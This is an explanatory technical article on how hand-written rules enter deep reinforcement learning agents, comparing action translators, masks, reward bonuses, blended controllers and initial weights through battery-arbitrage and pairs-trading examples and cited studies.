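# How hand-written rules change what a deep reinforcement learning agent learns

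## What a hand-written rule is and where it can enter a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent uses a neural network to choose its actions. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, driving, electricity storage and share trading.

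Learning by trial and error is slow, and mistakes can be harmful. People often know something about the task before training begins, such as how fast a battery can discharge, or that a robot's gripper should close only when there is an object between its fingers. Designers can write this knowledge down as a rule and build it into the agent in several places. The choice of place matters as well as the rule's content. For example, blocking an action can produce quite different behaviour from rewarding the agent for avoiding it.

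### The learning problem

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning*, model a battery that trades electricity as such a process. The state is the current price and the energy in the battery. The actions are to charge at the full rate, hold, or discharge at the full rate. In the simplest version, the reward is the money earned or spent.

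The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a dollar ten steps ahead counts for about 35 cents. The return is the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

and training tries to make its expected value as large as possible.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Expected return matters because charging a battery costs money at once and earns money only after a later sale, so an agent that considered only immediate rewards would never charge.

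Q-learning estimates Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the estimate towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and the learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to keep exploring. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. The maximum is easy to find among three actions but difficult to find among infinitely many, so Petre-Luca (2026), in *Enhancing Financial Algorithms for Pairs Trading using Reinforcement Learning*, chose a different kind of method for portfolio weights that can take any value in a range.

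That alternative, the policy gradient, adjusts the policy directly. If θ stands for the network's weights and J for the expected return, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log πθ(a | s) · A(s, a) ]

so each update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The difficulty is that one batch of lucky or unlucky experience can push the policy a long way in a bad direction. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, limits the damage. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

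min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated interval. With ε = 0.2, an action that had probability 0.10 and turned out well earns no further credit in that update once its probability passes 0.12. A second network, the critic, estimates the values from which PPO computes the advantages. Most of the trading and control agents in this field use PPO or a close relative.

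### What counts as a prior rule

A hand-written rule is a statement about good or permitted behaviour that people write before training. In *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and Gombolay (2019) give a simple rule for cart pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. The rule is to push the cart left if it is to the right of the centre, and otherwise to push it right.

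A demonstration records what someone did in the states that came up while they performed the task, and the agent has to generalise from there. A rule covers its whole domain, and a person can state it without balancing the pole in every position. *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that rules are more abstract than demonstration data and that experts find them easier to put into ordinary language. The difference can affect results. Silva and Gombolay tested one hand-written strategy for a small combat task in the video game StarCraft II. An agent that started with the strategy in its weights did better than one that first imitated the strategy and then trained by reinforcement learning, which did only about as well as the strategy itself.

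A learned reward model is a function that software fits to people's judgements of the agent's behaviour, so it is not hand-written. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out that such feedback conveys safety limits poorly when the limits are conditional or rarely matter. Hand-written rewards can also fail, because the designer may overlook a detail that the agent then exploits.

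An ordinary hyperparameter is a setting of the learning procedure, such as ε in PPO, which is meant to limit how much each update changes the policy. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.70 with ε = 0.3, and −0.39 with no limit. The setting strongly affects performance, but it doesn't specify how a robot should walk.

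The line between a hand-written rule and a technical setting is not always sharp. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, charge their battery agent $10 for every megawatt-hour it moves, to account for wear. Although this charge is a single number in a configuration file, it is a prior rule because it reflects a view about batteries that an operator with no interest in machine learning could dispute. The discount factor is harder to classify because it is partly a technical setting and partly a view about how much later money is worth. Rules that software infers fall outside the definition. Spieker (2021), in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes constraints that experts write from constraints that a program extracts from past failures, although both can run in the same device.

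### Five places to put a rule

A hard constraint is a rule that the executed action cannot break. A soft penalty takes away reward when the agent breaks a rule, so the agent can still break it if doing so increases its total reward.

| Entry point | What the designer writes | Can the agent break the rule? | Does the rule remain after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action translator | A fixed function from the network's raw output to a permitted action | No | Yes, as long as the translator stays in place |
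| Mask or filter | A test that removes forbidden actions before the choice, or replaces or corrects them afterwards | No, if the test is correct | Yes while the device runs; the network itself may not have learned the rule |
| Reward | A bonus for following the rule or a penalty for breaking it | Yes, if breaking it pays | Only as habits that the policy picked up |
| Blended controller | A hand-written controller whose output joins that of the network | Usually, to the extent that the network can outweigh the controller | Yes if the controller keeps a fixed share; otherwise it can fade |
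| Starting weights | Initial network weights that reproduce the rule | Yes, once training changes the weights | Not reliably |

The translator in Petre-Luca's thesis is a fixed formula that turns the network's single output, a number between −1 and 1, into a position in two shares. The proportions of the two shares never change, so no output can break the hedge.

A mask works one step later, after the network has scored every action. It sets the scores of forbidden actions to minus infinity, which gives those actions a probability of zero when the scores are converted to probabilities. Chen and colleagues use a mask to keep a battery's charge between 2% and 98% and to stop its power from changing too abruptly. They also switched the mask off in five policies that had finished training. A backup device then had to correct about 2,260 impossible requests per policy in the second test period,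 roughly a third of all decisions. The mask had enforced the rule throughout, and the networks had not learned it. The guarantee also depends on the test that decides which actions are forbidden. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers every safety-relevant feature of the real system, and the method does not apply without one.

Hand-written rules most often enter an agent through its reward, according to the survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022). This method needs no model of the environment, but the agent can still visit any state and take any action while it learns. The reward is not used after training, so from then on the rule affects the agent only through what the policy learned from the reward.

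A blended controller, or control prior, acts together with the network. In *KoGuN* (2020), fuzzy-logic rules (rules that can apply to a degree) produce a suggested action, and a learned module refines it. Training also adjusts the rules, so the final controller may differ from what people wrote.

A rule constrains the agent least when it only sets the network's starting weights. Silva and Gombolay convert a decision tree into a neural network in which each test becomes a smooth function. For the cart-pole rule, when the cart is two units to the right of centre, the untrained network gives "left" a probability of 0.88 and "right" 0.12. Training can then change these probabilities without restriction. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes how an ability can be lost during such training: early on, the agent rarely visits some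 part of the task, and its behaviour there deteriorates while it improves elsewhere. The networks in that work had acquired their abilities from earlier training, but the same could happen to weights that encode a written rule. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists some remedies, such as collecting new experience before the first update.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) sorts human advice by whether it alters the reward, the agent's preferences among actions, the policy's output or the policy itself. The five entry points above are also based on what the rule alters, but they separate rules the agent can break from rules it cannot.

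### Three questions about any rule

Which policies can the agent still express? Which of them is best under the reward used in training? Which one does training actually reach?

A translator or a mask shrinks the set of policies that the agent can express. The agent loses nothing if all the excluded policies were bad, but if the best one was among them, the agent can't learn it however long it trains. A reward term keeps the same set of policies but changes how they rank.

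Writing a rule into a network's starting weights changes where the search begins. This alone doesn't change which behaviours are possible or how they are ranked, but it can determine what the agent learns, because training explores only a small part of what is possible. In Silva and Gombolay's StarCraft combat task, a network that started with the rule in its weights reached an average score of 8.9, while the same architecture with random starting weights reached −1.3. Reversing the sign of about a tenth of the initial parameters lowered the score to 5.9. In the full game, the agent that started with the rules won 10.7% of its matches against the "hard" computer opponent before training and 26% afterwards. No other agent won a match at any level, including two that had access to the same strategy in another form. However, Silva and Gombolay protected the starting point in the full game by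 undoing any update that lowered the chance of winning.

One rule can bear on several of these questions, depending on when it operates. Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, tested this in mazes where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and fetch a ball. Their rule states when picking up, dropping and opening are possible, and triggers those actions when the conditions hold. A PPO agent without the rule succeeded in 88.8% of mazes. Adding the rule as a filter after training gave 90.0%, a difference well within the spread of the results. The filter could correct individual actions, but it could not take the agent to places it had never learned to reach. With the rule active during training as well, the agent only had to learn to navigate, and success rose to 98.2%. A third version trained part of the network to reproduce the rule,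 then removed the rule. It succeeded in 93.8% of mazes, again with a wide spread, but its actions were no longer guaranteed to follow the rule because the learned copy can deviate from it.

### A ban and a bonus for the same battery

*Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025) lists masks, constraints and penalties as ways to keep a battery within its limits. An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A battery holds one megawatt-hour, can fully charge or discharge in an hour, loses no energy and starts empty. Energy left over at the end is worth nothing. The rule is to charge only when the price is under $40.

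Suppose the price is $50 per megawatt-hour in the first hour and $90 in the next. If the rule bans buying at these prices, the battery stays empty and earns nothing. If the rule instead adds a bonus of $5 for each megawatt-hour bought under $40, the bonus doesn't apply, and the agent buys at $50, sells at $90 and makes $40 per megawatt-hour. The ban removes this policy, which is the best one. A penalty for buying at a high price would stop the agent from buying only if it exceeded $40 per megawatt-hour.

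Suppose the price falls from $30 to $28, then $26, then $24. Under the ban, the agent may charge at any time, but every purchase leads to a loss, so the best policy is to do nothing. Under the bonus, the best policy is to buy at $30, sell at $28, buy at $26 and sell at $24. This loses $4 in real money but collects $10 in bonuses. Every purchase follows the wording of the rule, even though the rule was meant to make money.

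A reward can carry the same advice without this fault. Wang and Zhang reward the agent for charging below a moving average of past prices and for discharging above it, in proportion to the gap. If the average is $40, buying at $30 gives a reward of 10 and selling at $28 gives −12. The total is −2, which matches the $2 lost, so the agent gains nothing from pointless trading. The average cancels out only approximately when it drifts or the agent discounts future rewards. This reward is related to a potential function, a hand-written score of how good a state is. It mainly changes the policy that training reaches. With plain profit as the reward, the immediate cost of charging made the agent too cautious. The new reward brought 166% more profit over 1,500 hours of random prices, and on real prices from New England the agent trained on plain profit made none. Wang and Zhang don't report the spread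 across seeds, the random starting points of training runs, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

None of this helps if the advice is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested a fixed rule that charges a battery when the price is somewhat below its weekly average and discharges it when the price is far above. On New York prices from spring 2020, when the gap between cheap and expensive hours had narrowed sharply, the rule lost $258.60 per two-week window. It moved about 33 megawatt-hours, so battery wear cost about $335, while income was about $76. The PPO agent mostly left the battery idle and made $18.04. In *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (2026), a simple charging cycle raised the cost of a day's electricity from $191.58 without a battery to $216.34. A DQN agent reduced the cost to $180.19, though on the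 same artificial day it had trained on.

### Terms from trading

Strictly, arbitrage is a riskless profit from a difference in prices. Traders also use the word for trades that carry risk. The battery's arbitrage relies on price differences between hours, and the later price may turn out worse than expected. Statistical arbitrage is a bet that an unusual gap between prices will close, as such gaps have tended to do in the past.

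A long position is a purchase that gains when the price rises. To take a short position, a trader borrows a share, sells it and buys it back later, gaining if the price has fallen. A portfolio is market-neutral if general market movements have little effect on its profit. Pairs trading aims for market neutrality by holding one share long and a related one short.

The Sharpe ratio measures investment return against risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of returns. Petre-Luca computes it from daily figures and annualizes it by multiplying by √252, since a year has 252 trading days. An average daily return 0.05% above the risk-free rate, with a daily volatility of 1%, gives a ratio of about 0.8.

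Turnover measures how much the agent trades at each step, and is the sum of the absolute changes in the portfolio weights. If an agent has half its capital long in one share and half short in another, and then reverses both positions, its turnover is 2. At a trading cost of ten basis points (0.1%) per unit of turnover, the reversal costs 0.2% of the portfolio's value.

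## A fixed hedge built into the agent's actions

Visa and Mastercard run similar card-payment businesses, and their share prices tend to move together. When one share becomes unusually expensive relative to the other, a pairs trader shorts it and buys the cheaper one, expecting the gap to close. The trade is market-neutral only if the two positions are in the right ratio. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Petre-Luca fixed that ratio in advance and let a PPO agent learn the rest.

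### How pairs trading works

The spread measures the gap between the two prices:

s = log x − β log y

Here x and y are the prices and β is the hedge ratio. Petre-Luca estimated a hedge ratio of 0.77 for Visa (x) and Mastercard (y) from 2016–2019 prices. If Mastercard rises by 1% and Visa by 0.77%, the spread stays the same.

Two prices are cointegrated if each wanders freely but their spread keeps returning to a stable average. High correlation is not enough, because two shares can move in the same direction on most days and still drift apart over the years. To test for cointegration, an analyst estimates how the two prices are related and then checks whether deviations from that relation tend to shrink. The half-life is the time a deviation takes, on average, to shrink by half. For Visa and Mastercard it was 16 trading days, so a deviation shrank by about 4% each day on average.

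Traders usually express the size of a deviation as a z-score:

z = (s − m) / d

where m and d are the average and standard deviation of the spread over a recent window. The best-known trading rule comes from a 2006 paper by Gatev and colleagues. As Yang and Malik describe it in *Reinforcement Learning Pair Trading* (2024), the trader opens a position when the spread is two standard deviations from its average and closes it when the prices cross again. The version in the Delft thesis enters at z = 2 or z = −2 and exits once z is within 0.5 of zero. If z reaches 3 or −3 instead, the rule accepts the loss and closes the trade. Between trades, the money earns 5% a year in a risk-free account.

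Suppose the spread has averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and it now stands at 0.54. The z-score is 2, so the rule shorts Visa and buys Mastercard, committing all its capital. If the spread falls to 0.51, the trade makes about 1.7% of the capital. If the spread widens to 0.56, the rule closes the trade at a loss of about 1.1%.

### From one number to two positions

The action translator turns the constrained agent's single output a, between −1 and 1, into portfolio weights, which are fractions of the agent's capital:

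h = a / (1 + β)

weights = [h, −βh]

With β = 0.77 and a = 0.5, h is 0.5 / 1.77, or about 0.28, and the second weight is about −0.22. An agent with $10,000 would hold about $2,800 of Visa, be short about $2,200 of Mastercard and keep the other $5,000 in cash. If Mastercard rose by 1% and Visa by 0.77%, the agent would gain about $22 on Visa and lose about $22 on Mastercard.

The sign of *a* decides which share the agent buys, and its size decides how much capital the agent commits. The absolute weights always add up to the absolute value of *a*, so the agent can't borrow. Changing *a* by 0.1 produces a turnover of exactly 0.1.

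For comparison, Petre-Luca also trained a free agent with three outputs. The first two set the direction and relative size of the two positions. The third, m, sets the total fraction of capital used to (m + 1) / 2. Outputs of 0.565, −0.435 and 0 reproduce the hedged position above. Outputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 put half the capital into each share, which is a bet that both will rise.

The classical rule needs only a = 1, a = −1 and a = 0, so the constrained agent could copy it closely. The agent observes the z-score and its latest change, the volatility of the spread and its own current positions, so it can tell whether it should be waiting to enter at 2 or to exit at 0.5. If the constrained agent does worse than the rule, training failed to find a better policy that the hedge allowed.

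### The experiment and its results

Petre-Luca started with eleven pairs of related US shares, kept eight, and focused on two whose spreads passed a cointegration test in both 2016–2019 and 2020–2023. These were Visa with Mastercard, and McDonald's with Yum, the owner of KFC. Home Depot and Lowe's passed only in the first period, and Coca-Cola and PepsiCo only in the second. A trader in 2019 could not have chosen the two main pairs this way, because the choice uses prices from the test period. It therefore favours every strategy that bets on the spread, including the classical rule.

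Four years of daily prices amount to only about a thousand observations, so the agents trained on simulated markets. For each pair, the simulator matches the spread's volatility, the frequency of its extreme moves and the speed at which it returns to its average. It also sometimes switches to turbulent periods in which the spread is more volatile and returns to its average weakly or not at all. These properties vary between episodes. The half-life of the spread's deviations from its average can range from half to double the measured value, and the hedge ratio can differ from its estimate by up to 6%.

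The reward for each day is

log(1 + R − c × turnover)

where R is the portfolio's return that day and c is the trading cost, either zero or ten basis points. The logarithm makes a loss hurt slightly more than an equal gain helps. Each agent trained for 250,000 steps with each of four seeds, and then traded the real prices of 2020–2023 with the hedge ratio still at its 2016–2019 value.

These are the results without trading costs. The ± figures show the spread across seeds, and exposure is the average share of capital committed to the two positions.

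| Pair | Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Exposure | Daily turnover | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa/Mastercard | Constrained agent | 0.32 ± 0.20 | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 7% ± 1% |
| | Free agent | 0.23 ± 0.21 | 0.76 ± 0.12 | 0.15 ± 0.04 | 11% ± 5% |
| | Classical rule | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 8% |
| | Holding both shares | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 11% |
| McDonald's/Yum | Constrained agent | −0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.02 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 4% ± 1% |
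| | Free agent | 0.27 ± 0.39 | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 0.37 ± 0.19 | 9% ± 5% |
| | Classical rule | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 8% |
| | Holding both shares | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 11% |

With ten basis points of cost, both in training and in the test, the results were as follows.

| Pair | Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Exposure | Daily turnover | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa/Mastercard | Constrained agent | −0.36 ± 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 3% ± 0% |
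| | Free agent | 0.36 ± 0.13 | 0.29 ± 0.16 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 10% ± 3% |
| | Classical rule | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 5% |
| | Holding both shares | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 11% |
| McDonald's/Yum | Constrained agent | −0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.00 | 2% ± 1% |
| | Free agent | 0.19 ± 0.47 | 0.13 ± 0.10 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 6% ± 3% |
| | Classical rule | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 7% |
| | Holding both shares | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 11% |

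The thesis gives conflicting Sharpe ratios for the constrained agent without costs. For Visa/Mastercard, the ratio is 0.22 in the text and 0.32 in the table. Either is possible, and both are well below the rule's 0.65. For McDonald's/Yum, it is 0.11 in the text and −0.15 in the table. The table is more plausible here, because an agent that earns 4% a year while cash pays 5% should have a negative ratio.

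The variation between seeds reflects luck in training but not in the market, since every run trades the same four years. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over four years is about 0.5, larger than most of the gaps in the tables. The classical rule beat the constrained agent in all four cases, and this comparison is more reliable than that standard error suggests because both trade the same spread and therefore share much of the same market luck.

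### What the constrained agent learned

The constrained agent learned which way to bet. On Visa/Mastercard, it tended to short the spread when it was high and buy it when it was low. The correlation between its position and the z-score was −0.81 without costs and −0.86 with them. Across all eight pairs, its returns also correlated with those of the classical rule (0.65). The hedge reduced the agent's decision to a single number but did not set the sign of that number, which the agent learned from the reward.

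The smaller problem also made training faster and steadier. The constrained agent improved little after early training, while the free agent kept making large gains on simulated data until about 250,000 steps. In the test without costs, the constrained agent's annual return varied by about one percentage point across seeds, and the free agent's varied by about five. The difference was smaller for Sharpe ratios, which varied equally for the two agents on Visa/Mastercard.

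The constrained agent did not learn when to stay out of the market. The classical rule commits either all its capital or none, so its average exposure equals the share of days it holds a position: 43% for Visa/Mastercard and 29% for McDonald's/Yum. The constrained agent committed about 80% of its capital on average. In one Visa/Mastercard test episode of about 200 days, it held no position 3% of the time without costs and 11% with them. It also kept making small trades when the spread was near its average and there was little to gain.

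With trading costs, the constrained agent's turnover fell by half or more, but it held large positions for longer and its exposure rose slightly. The free agent moved mostly into cash, and its time out of the market rose from 0% without costs to 65% with them in the same kind of episode.

### Where the classical rule gained its lead

Petre-Luca attributes the constrained agent's poor results under costs to its turnover. On Visa/Mastercard, however, the agent and the rule had the same turnover, 0.09 a day, and so paid the same costs, about 2.3% of capital a year. The agent kept an average of 17% of its capital in cash and earned about 0.9 percentage points of interest, while the rule kept 57% in cash and earned about 2.9. Subtracting interest from the agent's 3% annual return and the rule's 5%, then adding back costs, leaves both with about 4.4% from the spread, although the agent had almost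 twice the exposure. The figures are rounded, so this is approximate, but interest can account for the rule's whole lead.

The result therefore depends on the assumption that cash pays 5%. US short-term interest rates were close to zero for about half of the test period. With no interest, the agent and the rule would each have earned about 2% a year from the same trades on Visa/Mastercard. On McDonald's/Yum, the rule would still have earned more, about 3.5% a year against about 1% for the agent.

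The simulator may have encouraged the agent to stay invested. In the invented example above, the spread has a standard deviation of 0.02 and closes 4% of the gap to its average each day. A full position then earns more than cash, on average, whenever z is beyond about 0.4 in either direction. If there are no trading costs and the spread reliably returns to its average, an agent should be in the market most of the time. Waiting for z = 2, as the classical rule does, makes more sense if the relation between the two shares can break down. The simulator includes such breakdowns, but they may be too rare or too mild for the agent to learn the same caution. The thesis reports how the two agents performed on simulated data but not how the rule did, so it is unclear whether training failed to find the best policy for the simulator or found one that did not suit the real market.

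### Whether the action format matters

The free agent learned to stay out once trading had a cost, but the hedge may not be what prevented the other agent from learning this. Besides being able to drop the hedge, the free agent has a separate output for the size of its position, which could also explain the difference.

The free agent's separate size output could matter because PPO explores by adding random noise to the network's outputs. The software library that Petre-Luca used cuts any value beyond −1 or 1 back to the limit. An agent whose average output lies well past a limit therefore repeats the same action every day despite the noise, and causes no turnover. For the constrained agent, both limits mean a full position. To hold no position, it must keep a at exactly zero, in the middle of the range, where any noise causes a trade. The free agent can hold no position by pushing its size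 output to the lower limit. Trading costs would then drive the constrained agent towards full positions and the free agent towards cash, which is what happened. This explanation is an inference that the thesis does not test. A direct test would give the constrained agent separate outputs for direction and size, and leave the hedge in place.

The format can't be the whole explanation, because without costs the free agent had the same size output and still committed 76% of its capital on Visa/Mastercard. It could also profit from the rising market, since it typically bought both shares. With costs, its result on this pair is harder to explain by the market alone. Its positions earned roughly 7.7 percentage points a year before costs, on an average exposure of 0.29. Holding both shares all the time earned 11%, so holding a steady exposure of 0.29 would have earned about 3 points. The free agent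 either timed its trades well or was lucky in this period.

Yang and Malik compared two action formats. Their agents traded Bitcoin priced in euros against Bitcoin priced in pounds, minute by minute. One kind of agent could go long the spread, go short or close the position. The other output a single number from −1 to 1 that set both direction and size, as in the Delft thesis. PPO gained 1.9% with three actions. With the single number it lost 77.8%, and the number of trades rose from 1,304 to 3,443. A2C, a different learning algorithm, gained 9.9% with three actions and 31.5% with the single number, where it made only 229 trades. The classical rule gained 8.3%. The single number evidently allows overtrading but doesn't always cause it. The test covers one month and one pair, and Yang and Malik don't report how much results varied across random seeds, so the ranking of the algorithms may not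 hold elsewhere.

An agent with a separate action for staying out of the market may not use it well. *Mastering Pair Trading with Risk-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gave its agent three actions, one of which was to hold only cash. The agent traded two aircraft-leasing companies, AerCap and Air Lease, in eleven test periods of three months each. A version rewarded only for profit waited an average of 1.6 days between trades. When the reward also penalised variance, the average wait rose to 4.4 days and the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.87, though both figures varied a lot between periods. A fixed rule waited longest, 9.1 days, but still lost 9.8% a year. It entered trades at z = 1 and gave up on them at z = 2, which made it less cautious than the rule in the Delft thesis.

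In *Dynamic Multi-Pair Trading Strategy in Cryptocurrency Markets with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lebiedź and Ślepaczuk, 2026), an agent with a similar choice of actions did spend most of its time out of the market. Each month, fixed rules select 20 pairs of cryptocurrencies and set the hedge for each trade. A PPO agent with a memory of recent prices then decides every hour whether to be long, short or out. Based on the number and average length of its trades in 2025, it held a position in each pair about 21% of the time, close to the 19% of a fixed rule that entered at z = 3. A separate set of rules forced it to close some trades, but without them the figure was still only about 26%. The experiment differs from the Delft one in many ways besides the action format, including the market and the use of real prices for training. Still, the result is evidence that PPO can learn to stay out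 of a hedged trade. A designer who does not want to rely on learning can build a no-trade zone into the network.

### How neutral a frozen hedge is

The translator keeps the ratio between the two positions fixed, but the right ratio can change. Petre-Luca found that hedge ratios drift even for strongly cointegrated pairs. Suppose the true ratio for Visa and Mastercard rises from 0.77 to 0.90 while the translator keeps using 0.77. If Mastercard then falls by 10% and Visa by 9%, the spread measured with the true ratio doesn't change. But an agent with all its capital committed long Visa and short Mastercard loses about 0.7% of that capital because the market fell.

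The thesis describes the constrained agent's returns as market-neutral, but does not measure how they moved with the market. Lebiedź and Ślepaczuk measured this for their cryptocurrency agent. They re-estimate the hedge ratio every hour until a trade opens, then freeze it for the rest of the trade because constant adjustment would cost too much in fees. This hedge left the agent slightly more exposed to the market than positions of equal size in the two currencies did. When Bitcoin rose by 1% in a day, the agent gained about 0.18% on average with the estimated hedge, which was just statistically significant, and about 0.05% with equal positions, which was indistinguishable from zero.

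Equal positions also raised the agent's Sharpe ratio from 2.82 to 4.52, although its largest fall from a peak grew from 35% to 47%. The same change lowered the fixed trading rule's Sharpe ratio from 0.49 to −0.33 and increased its largest fall from 34% to 60%. Lebiedź and Ślepaczuk conclude that the agent's own choice of trades was already market-neutral and that the hedge only added friction. One trained agent and one year of prices are limited evidence for this, especially as Bitcoin's movements explained about 1% or less of the variation in the agent's returns with or without the hedge. The safer conclusion is that a hedge's value depends on which trades it is applied to, and that designers should measure neutrality instead of assuming it. They could also reward neutrality, which would let the agent give up some of it for profit.

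### Giving the agent a different part of the job

The Delft agent decides direction, timing and size together. Petre-Luca suggested using the z-score to determine when to trade and letting the agent choose only how much, but did not test this. Other researchers have kept the portfolio weights fixed and divided the remaining decisions differently.

Lebiedź and Ślepaczuk leave direction and timing to the agent and fix the size of each trade. Their main result is a Sharpe ratio of 2.82 in 2025, against 0.49 for the fixed rule. They had used only one seed until then, and it turned out to be the best of the five they eventually tried. The five seeds averaged 0.97, and the worst scored −0.07. Four of the five beat the rule, but the average largest fall was 45%, compared with 34% for the rule. All these figures include tenfold leverage, meaning positions ten times the size of the money behind them.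 The Sharpe ratios also use compound growth instead of average daily returns, which raises the ratios of fast-growing strategies, so they are not comparable with those from Delft.

The forced exits, which close a position when the spread returns to its average or moves too far the wrong way, mattered more for safety than for profit per trade. Without them, the same agent won 76% of its trades instead of 73%, but its largest fall grew from 35% to 65%. The agent was good at picking trades that would probably succeed, and the fixed exit rule made up for its weakness at abandoning the few that went badly wrong.

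Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information*, let the agent choose direction and size but help it recognise the state of the market. They assume that the spread's long-run average can jump between levels, called regimes. A low spread is a reason to buy if the average is above it, but to sell if the average has dropped below it. One neural network estimates the probability of each regime from recent prices, and a second uses these probabilities to decide how much to hold.

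In simulations where only the average changed, this agent earned a mean reward of 25.65. It did better than agents that received a forecast of the next price or an unlabelled summary of recent prices, but an agent that knew the true regime earned 110.17. Macrì and colleagues then traded Intel against a fund of semiconductor companies, using standard statistical methods to fix the weights. On the single test day, their agent earned 1.30 in the units of the rescaled spread, and a simple z-score strategy lost 0.17. The agent's average gain per step was only slightly larger than its standard error, so the profit could easily be luck. The researchers call the test a proof of concept.

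A second 2026 Delft thesis, Bankov's *Reinforcement learning for regime-aware pairs trading*, found a similar benefit on real prices. Bankov trained agents to decide when to enter and exit trades in corn and wheat futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a later date. A version with a separate agent for each market regime outperformed a single agent on the real data (p = 0.033). It did worse on generated data, which contained only one regime and so gave the extra agents nothing to specialise in. Results varied widely between training runs on both kinds of data. A version with a memory of past prices but no explicit regimes brought no significant improvement, so the gain on real prices seems to have come from giving the agents explicit regimes.

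## Blocking, replacing or correcting actions that break a rule

A fixed hedge shapes every action the agent takes, but many other rules forbid only certain actions in certain situations. For example, an empty battery cannot discharge, and a game character cannot open a door that isn't there. To enforce such rules, designers add a component that checks actions against them. Krasowski and colleagues sort these components into three kinds by what they do with a forbidden action.

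Suppose a battery can currently accept at most 2 megawatts, and the network would prefer to charge at 5.

- Masking removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so the agent can only pick a rate up to 2 megawatts.
- Replacement lets the agent choose freely, then swaps a forbidden choice for a permitted one that need not resemble it. The substitute can be a fixed fallback, such as leaving the battery idle, or a random permitted action.
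- Projection also acts after the choice, but it executes the nearest permitted action, which here is 2 megawatts.

Checking whether an action breaks a rule is a simple lookup in some tasks, but others require looking ahead because an action that is harmless now can make a later accident unavoidable. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this look-ahead check for small grid worlds, one of which has slippery ground near lava. The designer states that the agent must avoid lava. The software then uses a model of the grid to compute the risk of each action in each position, and masks the actions that are too risky.

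### Why a masked action receives no gradient

A network with a fixed list of actions gives each one a score, z. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z)

If a battery agent's three actions (charge, hold and discharge) all have a score of 1, each has a probability of 1/3. When the battery is empty, the mask in effect sets the score for discharging to minus infinity, and the probabilities become 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

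Now suppose the agent charges and earns a return of 1. The policy gradient changes the three scores in proportion to these numbers:

| | Charge | Hold | Discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| With the mask | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

The last entry is zero because the mask replaces the network's score with a constant, so changing that score would not change any probability. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) works through a four-action version of this example and proves that the resulting gradient is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy, so the mask does not distort learning.

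Masking impossible actions protects actions that are rarely possible but important. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied training without a mask in Craftax, a game with 43 actions. One of them, descending, works only on a staircase. An agent without a mask tries it elsewhere, gains nothing, and learns to avoid it. Because the same network weights score actions in every situation, descending also becomes less likely on staircases the agent has not yet reached. Its probability there fell from about 0.023 (1/43) to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames.

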